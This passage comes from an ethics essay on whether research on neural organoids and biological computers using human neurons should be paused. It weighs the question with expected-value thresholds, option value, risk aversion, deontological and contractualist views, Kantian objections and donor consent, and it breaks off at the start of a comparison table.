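Żuradzki complains that many writers, including Greely and Koplin and Savulescu, worry only about under-attribution, which means denying moral status to a being that has it, and not about over-attribution, which means granting it to a thing that lacks it. He thinks they should explain why anyone should prefer a ban when the chance of under-attribution is very slight. They could argue that an adviser on welfare should consider only the organoids and leave the patients to somebody else, but he doesn't find that obvious.

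The complaint is fair against anyone who would ban research over any nonzero risk, but less fair to Koplin and Savulescu, who would allow experiments on possibly conscious organoids for a good enough reason. Żuradzki also leaves out limited research for simplicity, although most serious proposals are for limits of some kind. Two other critics, Zilio and Lavazza, cited him to argue that a precautionary rule based on consciousness could lead people to overestimate the status of organoids. Browning and Veit (2023) replied in *Regulating Possibly Sentient Human Cerebral Organoids* that it was unclear why such a rule would do so.

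Whether under-attributing or over-attributing suffering is the worse error depends on the technology. *How to deal with risks of AI suffering* (2023) argues that for AI, under-attribution is much worse, because people could cheaply copy a suffering system trillions of times, while over-attribution only deprives them of some useful machines. *The Moral Status of AI and the Precautionary Principle* replies that the harms of over-attribution are more likely in the short term and have already begun, for instance in cases of "AI psychosis", delusions linked to chatbot use. Neither argument applies well to living neurons, because nobody can copy a culture like a file and few people are likely to become attached to one. For biological computing, the main harm of over-attribution is lost research and products.

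### The break-even probability

*The Moral Problem of Other Minds* (Sebo, 2018) compares three principles for treating a being that might be sentient. An "incautionary" principle permits people to treat it as non-sentient, while a precautionary principle requires them to treat it as sentient. Under an expected value principle, they multiply the probability that it is sentient by the moral value it would have if it were. Sebo finds the last two more plausible than the first.

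The expected value principle gives a simple threshold. Let *B* be the benefit of running a system, *H* the harm if the system suffers, and *p* the probability that it does. People get the benefit in either case, so the expected value of proceeding is *B* − *pH*. The value of a ban is zero. Proceeding is therefore better only if

*p* < *B*/*H*.

If the harm (*H*) would be a hundred times as large as the benefit (*B*), the break-even probability is 1 per cent. *B* includes only what people could not get in some other way, so it is small for a task that silicon does equally well. *H* grows with the number of beings and with how intensely and how long they suffer.

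A rule that treats every doubtful system as sentient effectively sets *p*, the probability of sentience, to 1. It therefore stops any activity whose possible harm exceeds its benefit, however unlikely the harm. *How to deal with risks of AI suffering* instead favours discounting a system's interests by the probability that it has any. A system with a 50 per cent chance of sentience would get half the weight of one that is certainly sentient. This uses more of the available information, but only if someone can estimate the probability.

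### When it pays to wait

The threshold is based on a choice between going ahead and never going ahead, but a moratorium postpones that choice. Economists have studied postponement since the 1970s, mostly in environmental decisions. In an example from the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, the owner of a forest can convert it to farmland now or preserve it for the time being. Preserving it for good would be worth 320 if the forest turned out to contain something valuable, such as useful genes, and 60 if it didn't. Preserving it now and converting it later would be worth 140 in either case. An owner who waits can find out which case holds and then choose the better option, but one who converts the forest at once can't get it back.

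The same method works for biological computing. Suppose, for illustration, that there are two periods of equal length. In each, a system provides a benefit of 1 and causes a harm of 100 if it suffers. At the end of the first period, scientists will have a perfect test for whether it suffers. The table gives the expected value of three strategies for three values of *p*.

| Strategy | *p* = 0.003 | *p* = 0.006 | *p* = 0.02 |
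|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed, with no way to stop | 1.4 | 0.8 | −2 |
| Wait for the test, then proceed if it is clear | 0.997 | 0.994 | 0.98 |
| Proceed, and stop if the test shows suffering | 1.697 | 1.394 | −0.02 |

In the middle column, each untested period is worth 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, so two are worth 0.8. Someone who waits gets nothing in the first period and an expected 0.994 in the second, from a 99.4 per cent chance of a benefit of 1. Someone who proceeds but can stop gets 0.4 in the first period and the same 0.994 in the second.

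At *p* = 0.006, therefore, waiting is better than proceeding only if nobody could stop the system later, so the case for a moratorium depends entirely on irreversibility. Above 0.01, waiting is better even if the system could be stopped, because a single untested period does more expected harm than good. Proceeding is better below about 0.005, whether or not the system could be stopped. Whether the industry could be stopped later therefore affects the decision only in the fairly narrow range from about 0.005 to 0.01.

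At *p* = 0.006, the net gain from waiting instead of committing is 0.994 − 0.8 = 0.194, which the OECD calls the *quasi-option value*. The test is worth more than that to someone who has already waited, because without it the second period would yield only 0.4 instead of 0.994. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, shows how the value of learning for someone who has waited is related to the net value of waiting when learning is possible.

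The case for waiting depends on the test. As the OECD notes, delay gains nothing if the ignorance can't be resolved. Without a test, waiting would yield 0.4, half as much as committing at once. If the test were uncertain to arrive, waiting would beat committing only if the chance of arrival were at least 67 per cent. No test of organoids or cultures is close to perfect, so a moratorium without a research programme could easily do worse than no moratorium. However, Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) show in *Scientific progress and irreversibility* that the prospect of better science can also be a reason to begin prevention earlier rather than to delay.

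### What "irreversible" means here

A biological computer is physically easy to stop. The cultures in a CL1 live for six months at most, and they die much sooner if nobody feeds them. The irreversibility that the Novel Minds Project fears is political, because an established industry would resist giving up its investment, as with factory farming. A commenter on the post *Pausing AI is the only safe approach to digital sentience* similarly argued that AI would be hard to withdraw once people used it everywhere.

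This kind of lock-in can be partial. If there were a 50 per cent chance that regulators could stop the industry after a bad test result, proceeding would be worth about 1.1 in the example, halfway between 0.8 and 1.394 and slightly more than waiting. Waiting is better only if that chance is below about one in three. A government could raise the chance by issuing licences that expire, which might sacrifice less of the benefit than a moratorium would.

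Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, distinguishes irreversibility as a loss of flexibility from irreversibility as the loss of something distinctive and irreplaceable. Past suffering is irreversible in a sense similar to the second, since no later policy can undo it. But *H* already includes that suffering, so adding a penalty for irreversibility may count it twice.

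A pause can also cause irreversible losses. The OECD's discussion of climate policy describes two irreversibilities, the money sunk into prevention and the warming that occurs while governments wait. For organoids, the corresponding losses are the patients who die before a delayed treatment arrives and the research teams that break up. The simple example sets the value of waiting in the first period to zero, so these losses are included in *B* but not shown separately.

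### A thousand identical units

The Singapore partners may expand to as many as 1,000 CL1 units. Multiplying both *B* and *H* by 1,000 doesn't change their ratio, so the break-even probability stays at 1 per cent, but the range of possible results becomes much wider.

Identical units have correlated risks of suffering, because they contain the same kind of cells in the same arrangement and whichever theory of consciousness is true applies to all of them. If each of the 1,000 units has a 0.6 per cent chance of suffering and their risks are perfectly correlated, there is a 99.4 per cent chance that none suffers, for a gain of 1,000, and a 0.6 per cent chance that all do, for a loss of 99,000. The average net value over one period is 400. Independent risks would give the same average, but about six units would suffer and the net value would probably be close to 400. There would be about a 4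 per cent chance of a loss, which would usually be small.

Someone who cares only about expected value would be indifferent between the two cases. Many people are not indifferent, and Clatterbuck shows in *Prioritizing animals of uncertain sentience* that for them the result depends on which kind of risk they dislike.

The philosopher Lara Buchak developed a theory that allows for people who want above all to avoid the worst outcomes. Such a person starts from the value of the worst outcome and gives reduced weight to the chance of doing better, for example by squaring its probability. In the correlated case, the worst outcome is −99,000, and there is a 0.994 chance of doing 100,000 better. Squaring 0.994 gives about 0.988, so the project is worth roughly −99,000 + 98,800 = −200, and this person would reject it. If the risks were independent, the same method would still value the project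 at about 260. This form of risk aversion lowers the break-even probability for the correlated project from 1 per cent to about 0.5 per cent. It is much milder than maximin, under which only the worst case counts.

Others dislike the risk that their efforts will achieve nothing. Clatterbuck compares helping 100 million farmed shrimp, assumed to have a 10 per cent chance of being sentient, with helping 1,000 people at a similar cost. The expected gain is 100,000 for the shrimp and 40,000 for the people. But there is a 90 per cent chance that helping the shrimp does no good, and when Clatterbuck squares the probability of making a difference, the figure for the shrimp falls to 10,000.

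For biological computing, this second attitude leads a person to defend whatever already exists. If the machines are already running, a person who fears futility will oppose a ban, because it has a 99.4 per cent chance of merely destroying benefits. If nobody has built them yet, the same person will oppose building them, because doing so has a small chance of making the world much worse. With *p* = 0.006 and squared probabilities, neither starting the industry nor stopping it is acceptable on this attitude. This gives campaigners another reason to act early, though it may also be a reason to distrust the attitude.

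A third group avoids acting on probabilities that have little evidence behind them. Clatterbuck thinks this favours either helping beings that are certainly sentient or funding research on those that might be. For organoids, that would mean using them for medicine or developing tests for their sentience, and this reasoning gives little support to a permanent ban.

Correlation also has an advantage, because testing one unit provides evidence about all the others. Suppose a company ran one unit in the first period and the other 999 only if the test found no suffering. The expected value would be about 994, almost the same as if the company had held back all 1,000 until it had a result, and at most one unit would have suffered before then. If scientists can learn only from working systems, a pilot is far better than a pause, which would produce no test result and have an expected value of 400.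 The pilot's result might not apply to a different design, so each new type of tissue would need its own pilot.

### What counts as harm and benefit

People who agree on every probability can still disagree about *B* and *H*. Someone who gives priority to reducing suffering might count it ten times as heavily as an equal amount of happiness. With that weighting, the break-even probability for a machine whose benefits are convenience and profit falls from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, and waiting is the better choice at *p* = 0.006 even if the machine is easy to stop. On the strictest suffering-focused views, no amount of pleasure can make up for severe suffering, so pleasure could not justify even a small risk of it.

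Medical research is different because its benefits are reductions in suffering. If *B* consists entirely of pain patients would be spared, the extra weight applies to both sides and cancels out. A suffering-focused consequentialist could therefore oppose organoids that detect fraud and support identical organoids that help cure epilepsy.

Total utilitarians, who want the greatest total well-being across all beings, have to add a third term for the possibility that the machines are happy. If *q* is the probability that a system has a good life and *G* is the value of that life, the expected value of proceeding becomes *B* − *pH* + *qG*. When happiness is as likely as suffering and equally large, the last two terms cancel, and the machine is worth building for its ordinary benefits alone.

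The discussion of *Pausing AI is the only safe approach to digital sentience* includes a stronger form of this argument. A commenter objects that a long moratorium on sentient AI would make society averse to creating new minds, and that this aversion could become permanent and prevent enormous numbers of happy lives. The author, Holly Elmore of the campaign group PauseAI US, replies that a randomly chosen possible mind is more likely to suffer, and that it is wrong to create a life of suffering but not wrong to forgo creating a happy one. The commenter grants that people who care mainly about suffering would find a long moratorium much easier to justify.

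Elmore's post gives no evidence for her estimate, and the commenter has none for the claim that a pause would make people hostile to new minds. A pause might equally teach people to treat such minds well. The argument is also weaker for neuron cultures, since no company is trying to make happy ones and nobody knows how to. A total utilitarian who expects a very long future might well accept a short delay if it improved the chance that later minds would be happy.

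Medical benefits are the most familiar reason for going ahead. Nita Farahany, a law professor at Duke University, calls organoid research "our best hope" of relieving much of the suffering caused by neurological and psychiatric disorders (Cottier, 2023, *Artificial Brains May Pose a Startling Ethical Dilemma*). Some observers think it would be unethical to stop. But nobody seems to have published an estimate of how many treatments a moratorium would delay, or by how long. The benefit lost would also be much smaller than the total value of organoid medicine. A five-year pause on brainstem organoids would affect only the discoveries that depend on them, and would delay most of those rather than prevent them.

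Replacing animals with organoids, which WellBeing International, an animal welfare organisation, also counts in organoids' favour, can change the result. Let *M* be the suffering of the animals that scientists would use if they couldn't use organoids. A ban then means losing *B* and causing *M*, so the threshold rises from *B*/*H* to (*B* + *M*)/*H*. If *B* and *M* are both 1 and *H* is 100, it rises from 1 to 2 per cent. If the organoids would suffer no more than the animals they replace, the threshold is at least 1, and proceeding is at least as good as a ban even if the organoids certainly suffer. This is a strong argument for replacing a hundred mice with one small organoid, but it fails if laboratories use organoids in addition to the mice.

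### Tiny probabilities of vast harm

As *H* grows, the threshold *B*/*H* approaches zero. Suppose a flat culture has a one-in-a-trillion chance of suffering, but someone imagines a future industry whose suffering would be a quadrillion times as large as the benefit. The expected harm is then a thousand times the benefit. A campaigner could answer every reduction in *p* with an increase in *H*, so no evidence short of proof would be enough to permit the work.

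Eliezer Yudkowsky named this problem in a 2007 blog post, *Pascal's Mugging*. In *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom 2009), an unarmed mugger asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet, which is worth one happy day to him. The mugger claims to have magic powers and offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days in return. Pascal thinks the chance that the mugger will deliver is one in 10 quadrillion. He therefore expects to gain about 100 happy days in exchange for one, and hands over the wallet.

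In philosophy, *fanaticism* is the view that even a tiny chance of a large enough good is better than a certain, moderate good. *Tiny probabilities of great value* describes a charity with one chance in 10<sup>26</sup> of saving 10<sup>27</sup> lives. This charity saves ten lives on average, so an expected value maximiser would prefer it to one that saves one person for certain.

Most people find this absurd, but it is hard to avoid. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying person who is sure of one more year of happy life. The devil offers ten years with a probability of 0.999, then a hundred years with a probability 0.1 per cent lower again, and so on. Each trade looks good, but after 50,000 of them the chance of getting anything is less than one in 10<sup>21</sup>. Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory has at least one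 of three unattractive implications. On a *reckless* theory, the whole series of trades is worth taking. On a *timid* theory, in some cases no increase in the prize, however large, justifies a tiny loss of probability. On the third kind of theory, A can be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C.

A parallel problem arises for suffering. The reckless view is to accept many years of certain suffering to avoid a minute chance of vastly more. One could avoid this view by putting an upper limit on how bad suffering can be, but Beckstead and Thomas are especially sceptical of such a limit, since further years of a bad life don't seem to matter less and less. Ordinary caution doesn't solve the problem either, because on the standard theory a person could become timid about terrible outcomes by being extremely willing to gamble on them, which is a strange attitude for a regulator.

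### Ignoring very small chances

In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, the philosopher Bradley Monton proposes a more direct solution, treating very small probabilities as zero whatever is at stake. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* discusses several objections. One is that any cut-off seems arbitrary. Another is that a person who ignores all chances below the cut-off can't explain why a missile with one chance in a billion of stopping an asteroid is better than one with half that chance. A third concerns collective action. If a billion people could each make a moderate sacrifice to reduce the risk of extinction by one in a billion, they should all do it, but none of them would if they used a cut-off of one in 100 million.

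Beckstead and Thomas add that describing outcomes in enough detail puts the probability of each one below the cut-off. They suggest an improved version of the rule that gives almost no weight to the extreme ends of the range of outcomes, but they think it has implausible results too.

Rethink Priorities finds rounding a small probability down to zero easier to defend when the number reflects ignorance. A roulette wheel has known odds, and an anti-asteroid missile might too. Pascal has no model for calculating the odds that a mugger is telling the truth, so his "one in 10 quadrillion" is far more precise than his evidence. When the evidence can't distinguish one in a trillion from one in a quadrillion, people may reasonably leave such possibilities out of the calculation.

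The claim that a CL1 culture suffers seems to belong in this second group. Nobody has a model that yields a small but definite chance, and a figure such as one in a trillion would only be a way of saying "very unlikely". That supports Birch's decision to set such possibilities aside. It doesn't justify setting aside the possibility that an organoid with a working brainstem suffers, because evidence supports that possibility and its probability may not be tiny. A company also shouldn't apply a probability cut-off to each unit separately, because the units share the same risk and the relevant probability is the one for the whole type of machine.

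Two other replies keep ordinary expected-value reasoning. The philosopher Richard Chappell argues that Pascal should trust the mugger less as the promise gets bigger. Similarly, the larger the imagined industry of suffering cultures, the less likely anyone is to build it. Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, suggest a "many muggers" response. The mugger's reward stands out because he has mentioned it, but refusing may bring equally improbable rewards. A moratorium might, through an unlikely chain of events, prevent a vast amount of happiness or cause a vast amount of suffering. Such remote possibilities may roughly cancel against their opposites unless there is a reason to think one is more likely than the other.

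*Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024) argues that formal decision theory breaks down when the values at stake are huge. It adds that people managed without the theory for most of history and can set it aside when it leads to paradox. That is reasonable advice about imagined industries of astronomical size. For a laboratory or a rack of machines, the values are modest and the theory still works, if someone can supply the numbers.

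### The numbers nobody has

Nobody can supply most of these values at present, and the most obvious gap is *p*. *Neural organoids*, a paper on how to handle the possibility of sentience, concludes that existing measures of neural activity are unreliable for current cortical organoids because these lack the structure that most evidence-based theories presuppose. Nobody can say whether *p* is above or below 1 per cent for an organoid with a working brainstem, either.

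*How to deal with risks of AI suffering* acknowledges that choosing a probability can feel like picking a number at random, and proposes a procedure called "explicit deliberation". A varied group of experts would discuss each kind of system, state their probabilities and give their reasons. Others would then look for errors, such as an exaggerated view of what a system can do, and adjust the estimates or give them less weight. The procedure is meant for AI, and the paper notes that some of its claims may need qualification for neural organoids. Deliberation could still expose bad reasoning about organoids, but it can't create evidence. If ten experts agreed on a probability of 0.6 per cent, their agreement would not show that the true figure is below 1 per cent.

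*H* is just as hard to estimate. No accepted method compares a possible moment of distress in a million neurons with an hour of human pain, and nobody knows whether such a culture could also have good experiences. The ratio of 100 in the example could be wrong by a factor of a thousand in either direction, which would lower the threshold from 1 per cent to one in 100,000 or raise it above 100 per cent, where no probability could meet it. Nobody knows how soon a reliable test will exist or how likely a government would be to close a profitable industry.

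People could measure the benefits soonest. A regulator could ask laboratories which experiments they would cancel under a moratorium, which they would move to animals, and how many animals they would use. It could ask a computing company what its machines do that silicon can't, and how much energy they use per task. If the machines offered no advantage over silicon, the benefit *B* would be close to zero, and even a small credible risk of suffering would outweigh it.

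## Rule-based reasoning, and where the three frameworks disagree

Many people doubt that any calculation of this kind can settle how to treat a being that might suffer. On rule-based, or deontological, views, some acts are wrong because they break a duty or violate a right, even when the outcome would be better. In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney offers a simple test for such views, which is to ask whether a person should do the forbidden thing once to prevent several later cases of it. A consequentialist might create one suffering organoid to learn how to spare five others, while someone who accepts a strict duty not to create suffering beings would refuse.

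Such a duty is easy to apply when everyone knows the facts. Ethicists often assume this knowledge in their debates, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* points out that principles developed this way are hard to extend to cases of risk. Nobody growing an organoid with a working brainstem would know whether the duty applied to it.

### How much risk a duty allows

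The same problem came up earlier over human-pig chimeras, which scientists would make by injecting human stem cells into a pig embryo so that it grows a human organ for transplant. The worry is that human cells might also reach the brain and give the animal a more human mind. In *Moral uncertainty and the farming of human-pig chimeras*, Koplin and Wilkinson (2019) imagine a future in which surgeons get replacement kidneys from such pigs. In X per cent of cases no pig organ will grow, so the surgeons take the kidneys from a human infant instead, killing it a few minutes after birth. Koplin and Wilkinson ask what value of X would be acceptable. People with strong deontological views might say zero. A consequentialist might accept a somewhat higher figure because the kidneys save lives, though Koplin and Wilkinson expect that most people would still want X to be quite low.

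Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, argues that a believer in absolute duties has only three possible answers to such questions, and that all of them cause trouble:

- *Zero tolerance.* The duty forbids any act with a nonzero chance of breaking it. An absolute duty to keep promises would then forbid almost everything, since a person may always have forgotten a promise that the act would break.
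- *Maximal tolerance.* The duty applies only when the violation is certain. Since almost nothing is certain, the duty would hardly ever apply. No one will ever be certain that an organoid suffers.
- *A threshold.* The duty applies once the probability of a violation exceeds some level *t*. Below *t*, a good enough outcome can justify the act.

Zero tolerance might still work if the duty covered only *intended* harm. According to the doctrine of double effect, it can be permissible to cause a harm as a foreseen side effect when it would be wrong to cause the same harm on purpose. A laboratory that studies epilepsy doesn't intend its organoids to suffer. But if a model of post-traumatic stress works only when the tissue feels stress, or a computer learns from unpleasant stimulation, the suffering is the means. Limiting the duty to intended harm doesn't remove the uncertainty, though, because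 a technician who deliberately punishes a piece of tissue may not know whether it can feel anything. Huemer makes a parallel objection about a person who deliberately harms someone who may or may not be innocent.

Critics ask why the threshold should be at one level rather than another. Tarsney derives a level from *stochastic dominance*. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach at least one. Suppose a scientist can study a disease with ordinary tissue, worth 5, or with brainstem tissue, worth 20 because the data are better. If the brainstem tissue can suffer, using it is worse than any ordinary loss, and using ordinary tissue instead fulfils a duty, which is better than any ordinary gain. The table shows each option's chance of reaching at least each level of value if the probability of suffering is 50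 per cent.

| Option | At least 5 | At least 20 | Duty fulfilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tissue | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Brainstem tissue | 50% | 50% | 0% |

The scientist should choose ordinary tissue because it is never less likely than brainstem tissue to reach a given level and is sometimes more likely. The argument would no longer apply at a probability of 49 per cent, because brainstem tissue would then have a 51 per cent chance of reaching 20, against 49 per cent for ordinary tissue. The threshold falls if the benefit is also in doubt. It would be 40 per cent if there were a one-in-three chance that the brainstem tissue would produce misleading data and do harm.

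This gives deontologists a principled but very permissive minimum. Tarsney accepts that it seems wrong for serious duties, since a judge shouldn't punish a defendant who has a 49 per cent chance of being innocent. Few people would put the probability that any planned organoid suffers as high as 40 per cent, so campaigners for a moratorium need a stricter threshold and a separate argument for it.

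### When small risks add up

*Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Jackson and Smith, 2006) illustrates a further problem for any threshold with an example of two skiers. Each is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to stop a skier is to shoot. Shooting is right if the skier is a murderer and absolutely wrong if the skier is oblivious. Suppose the chance that each skier is innocent is just below the threshold. It is then permissible to shoot either one. But the chance that at least one is innocent is above the threshold, so it seems wrong to shoot both.

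The same thing happens with small experiments. Suppose a rule forbids any activity with more than a 1 per cent chance of creating a being that suffers, and each experiment has a 0.5 per cent chance. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* experiments creates such a being is 1 − 0.995<sup>*n*</sup>.

| Experiments | Independent risks | One shared risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
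| 2 | just under 1% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 4.9% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 39% | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | 0.5% |

Each experiment is permissible on its own, but three together break the rule, and a thousand are almost certain to create something that suffers. In the right-hand column, the experiments are identical, so their risks are perfectly correlated and the total risk doesn't grow with the number of experiments.

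The threshold still gives a strange result once we account for shared risk, because it limits only the chance of *any* violation, not the number of beings that would suffer. A laboratory could grow a thousand identical organoids, with an average of five sufferers, and stay within the rule. Another laboratory that grew one organoid of each of three unrelated designs, with an average of 0.015 sufferers, would break it.

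Tarsney's own solution is to judge each choice separately and never add up the risks. He admits that this has odd consequences. Shooting both skiers with one bullet would be permissible, but only if they could also be shot one at a time. Likewise, an operator would be allowed to start twenty organoids with a master switch, but only if each organoid also had its own switch. The alternative is to give each person a lifetime budget of moral risk, which Tarsney also finds implausible because it could forbid one scientist to run an experiment that a less experienced colleague could run.

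A regulator can't treat the experiments as separate choices, even if individual scientists do, because licensing a thousand of them is a single decision with a foreseeable overall result. Huemer gives the example of criminal courts. Any legal system that punishes the guilty will eventually punish someone innocent, so an absolute rule against punishing the innocent seems to forbid courts altogether. Most people accept courts if the procedures are careful and the errors rare. An absolutist who would refuse every organoid licence has to explain why research is different. One possible reason is that societies need courts but may be able to do without some kinds of organoid.

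*Deontological decision theory* (Barrington, 2022) describes rounding very small chances down to zero as a way for absolutist theories to give enough guidance under risk. But the ignored chances still add up, just as tolerated ones do.

Tenenbaum (2017), in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, thinks it is a mistake to treat a risky act as a less serious version of a forbidden one. In his example, a truck driver is taking food to a town with a famine, and the only quick route crosses farmland where children may be playing. Tenenbaum agrees that the chance of hitting a child affects whether the driver may go, but he denies that the driver should multiply that chance by the wrongness of killing. He holds that duties apply to intentional acts, and that crossing a field that is almost certainly empty is a different kind of act from killing a child, so it needs its own rule.

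On Tenenbaum's approach, growing tissue that might suffer is a separate kind of act from torturing an animal, rather than one-hundredth as wrong. The rule for it could consider the purpose, the safeguards and the alternatives, which seems closer to how ethics boards think. The approach also lends itself to judging a research programme as a whole, since the programme is what the scientists intend. But it gives no number, and people who disagree about organoids will probably also disagree about which rule applies.

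### What each being could object to

Some defenders of thresholds reply that duties are owed to individuals. The objection to harming one organoid doesn't become stronger because another laboratory has grown a second, so there is nothing to add up. *Contractualism*, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's theory, takes this idea furthest. On this theory, an act is wrong if any principle that allowed it would be one that somebody could reasonably reject. Contractualists compare the strongest individual objections to each principle and don't add up small ones, so slight inconvenience to a million customers can't outweigh one being's agony. A representative could object on behalf of a tissue, which can't argue for itself.

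Contractualists disagree about when to assess the objections. *Ex ante* contractualists look at each individual's prospects before anyone knows the outcome, so they discount an objection by the probability of the harm. *Ex post* contractualists look at the harms individuals end up suffering. Suppose a company grows a thousand organoids, each with an independent 0.5 per cent chance of severe distress. Let that distress count as 100 and the burden on a customer who has to use silicon instead count as 1.

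Before the outcome is known, each organoid's complaint is 0.5 per cent of 100, or 0.5. The customer's complaint against a ban is 1, so the machines are permissible on the ex ante view. Afterwards, about five organoids will have suffered, each with a complaint of 100, so the machines are impermissible on the ex post view. The two views are closer for medical research. If a patient would lose a 10 per cent chance of relief from a condition that also counts as 100, the patient's ex ante complaint is 10, which clearly outweighs the organoid's. Ex post, a patient who went without treatment and an organoid that suffered have equally strong complaints.

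Both versions have problems. The ex post view might forbid many ordinary activities, such as driving, that are nearly certain to harm somebody. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that the ex ante view can't explain why society owes compensation to the victims of useful but risky practices. Nobody could compensate an organoid, especially one that has already been destroyed, so anyone who thinks such practices are fair only because the victims receive compensation has an extra reason to object to computing with organoids.

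*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes a third version, which discounts complaints by objective risk instead of by what people know. This would make a large difference to organoids, because whether a type of tissue can suffer is probably an unknown fact rather than a matter of chance. If so, an organoid that would suffer has a complaint at full strength, however unlikely scientists think its suffering is, and an organoid that can't suffer has no complaint. That seems a fair description of what people would owe the organoid, but it gives no guidance to a regulator who doesn't know whether the organoid can suffer.

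### Making a being in order to use it

Immanuel Kant held that people must never treat humanity merely as a means. In biological computing, people make a living system for a task and throw it away when it wears out. If the system had moral status, a Kantian might object to this treatment even if the system never felt pain.

Koplin and Wilkinson give a strong example, *infant organ harvesting*, in which doctors grow a human fetus with an organ that matches a patient, deliver the baby and kill it within minutes. Almost no one would accept this, even though it saves a life and the baby might feel nothing. The baby's undeveloped mind doesn't excuse the killing, because it would have developed if the doctors had let the baby live. Koplin and Wilkinson use this point against people who say that chimeras would die too young to acquire human abilities.

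The argument transfers poorly to organoids. An organoid would not grow into a person if left alone, so destroying it does not deprive it of that future. Kant also meant the rule to protect rational beings, and even a sentient organoid would be unlikely to reason. Some modern Kantians extend the duty to animals, which might also cover an organoid with an animal's feelings. But that extension is contested, and it is also uncertain whether an organoid feels anything.

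The word "merely" also matters. Some parents conceive a child partly so that its cells can treat a sick sibling. They use the child, but they also love and raise it for its own sake. Nobody cares for a rented organoid in that way. A company could show some of that concern by monitoring the organoid for distress and stopping when it appeared. It is unclear whether that would be enough, since people also look after farm animals and may still be using them merely as means.

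The Kantian objection applies as strictly to medicine as to commerce, unlike most arguments against biological computing. Harvesting organs from infants is wrong even though its purpose is excellent. Anyone who relies on this objection to stop a company from renting out sentient tissue should also be ready to stop a hospital from experimenting on it.

### Rules that apply even if nothing suffers: donor consent

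The human cells in a biological computer came from a donor, whose rights don't depend on any theory of consciousness. In July 2026, researchers argued in *Nature* that donors have often not agreed to this use. Exame's *Células cerebrais humanas podem virar computadores* (2026) reports that the researchers consider consent a more immediate question than whether organoids become conscious.

Most of the cells come from volunteers who gave tissue for medical or biological studies. Many biobanks, which store such samples, ask for *broad consent*, which lets scientists use a sample in unspecified future research. The *Nature* article argues that this may not be enough for computing. Someone who gives tissue for cancer research may not imagine it being used in a commercial computer. Consent forms rarely mention engineering or computing, and some donors worry especially about commercial uses of brain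 organoids.

The article cites the case of the Havasupai, a Native American people in Arizona, as a warning. In the 1990s members of the tribe gave blood for diabetes research. Years later they learned that scientists had also used it to study ancestry and mental illness, and the dispute went to court.

The group recommends independent oversight committees for biocomputing, and Qazinform's *Lab-grown brain computers spark new ethical debate* gives its three preferred routes in order:

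1. Scientists should create new stem cell lines from donors who explicitly agree to biocomputing.
2. If that isn't possible, they should ask earlier donors to renew their consent.
3. Only if neither is feasible should an independent ethics committee decide whether scientists may use the existing samples.

The authors accept that renewed consent may be hard to get for old samples, because some donors are impossible to identify or contact. But the first route looks fairly easy. One donor's stem cells can supply neurons indefinitely, so a company might be able to build a thousand machines with cells from a handful of people who understood what they were agreeing to. The third route should therefore seldom be necessary for a new commercial product, though it may be for older research that depends on a particular patient's cells.

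The argument builds on earlier work about organoids. Greely had argued that broad consent is not enough for controversial uses such as brain organoid research, and that scientists should go back to donors who gave only broad consent. In *The Donation of Human Biological Material for Brain Organoid Research* (2024), Kataoka, Gyngell and colleagues found only one study of what donors think. Its researchers interviewed 28 Dutch citizens, many of whom were willing to donate for brain organoids if they received enough information. The interviewees raised moral concerns when asked to imagine that the organoids might be conscious. Many opposed organoids with advanced mental abilities, and some opposed any form of consciousness, because they worried about misuse, human uniqueness or the organoid's welfare.

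Twenty-eight people in one country can't show what most donors want, and Kataoka and colleagues call the evidence tentative. But the case for asking donors about computing doesn't depend on that evidence. Broad consent usually covers future *biomedical* research, so even a generous reading of the form doesn't cover using the cells to detect credit card fraud.

Even when donors are asked to consent to a specific project, a scientist who can't say whether an organoid will be conscious can't fully inform them. Kataoka and colleagues think that donors can accept a good deal of uncertainty, but that very great uncertainty may invalidate their consent. They see little problem with consent for current simple organoids. Nita Farahany, quoted in The Scientist's *As Neural Organoid Research Accelerates, Scientists Discuss Ethics*, prefers continual governance to broad consent and suggests advisory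 panels that could include patients' families. Some genomics projects already let donors change their permissions over time, but if a donor withdrew from a computing project, the company might already have sold machines containing their cells.

Kataoka and colleagues also identify a limit of consent that the debate had overlooked. Consent can justify a risk to the person who gives it, but not harm to somebody else, and a conscious organoid would be somebody else. They compare this with research on human-animal chimeras, where the cell donor's consent doesn't remove the need to protect the animal. If researchers treat the organoids badly, donors become complicit, even if their own values permit such treatment. Kataoka and colleagues therefore propose consent to each specific project, a promise to donors that scientists will protect the organoids, and precautions to keep that promise.

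Donor consent is thus an unusual ground for a moratorium. It can justify stopping a machine that almost certainly feels nothing, but it does not protect a machine that does feel something if the donor consented. It also gives no reason to stop chips that use mouse neurons. Its great practical advantage is that a company can meet the condition by finding willing donors, whereas nobody knows when a reliable test for sentience will exist.

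The Asilomar Conference's *Toward Global Oversight of Human Neural Organoid and Assembloid Research* (2026), which followed a meeting of specialists in California in November 2025, makes donor consent one of four core ethical domains. But Britain's Human Tissue Act of 2004, which aimed to improve consent after scandals in which hospitals had kept organs, doesn't cover neural organoids. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Neural Organoids Ethical and Governance considerations* points out that the Act doesn't extend to anything scientists make from human cells outside the body.

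### Four cases under three frameworks

The precautionary, consequentialist and rule-based frameworks often agree, and their differences are easiest to see in particular cases. The table compares a CL1-type chip, two uses of a sentience candidate (such as an organoid with a working brainstem), and an imaginary system designed to feel pleasure but never pain.

| Case | Precautionary | Consequentialist | Rule-based |
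|---|---|---|---|
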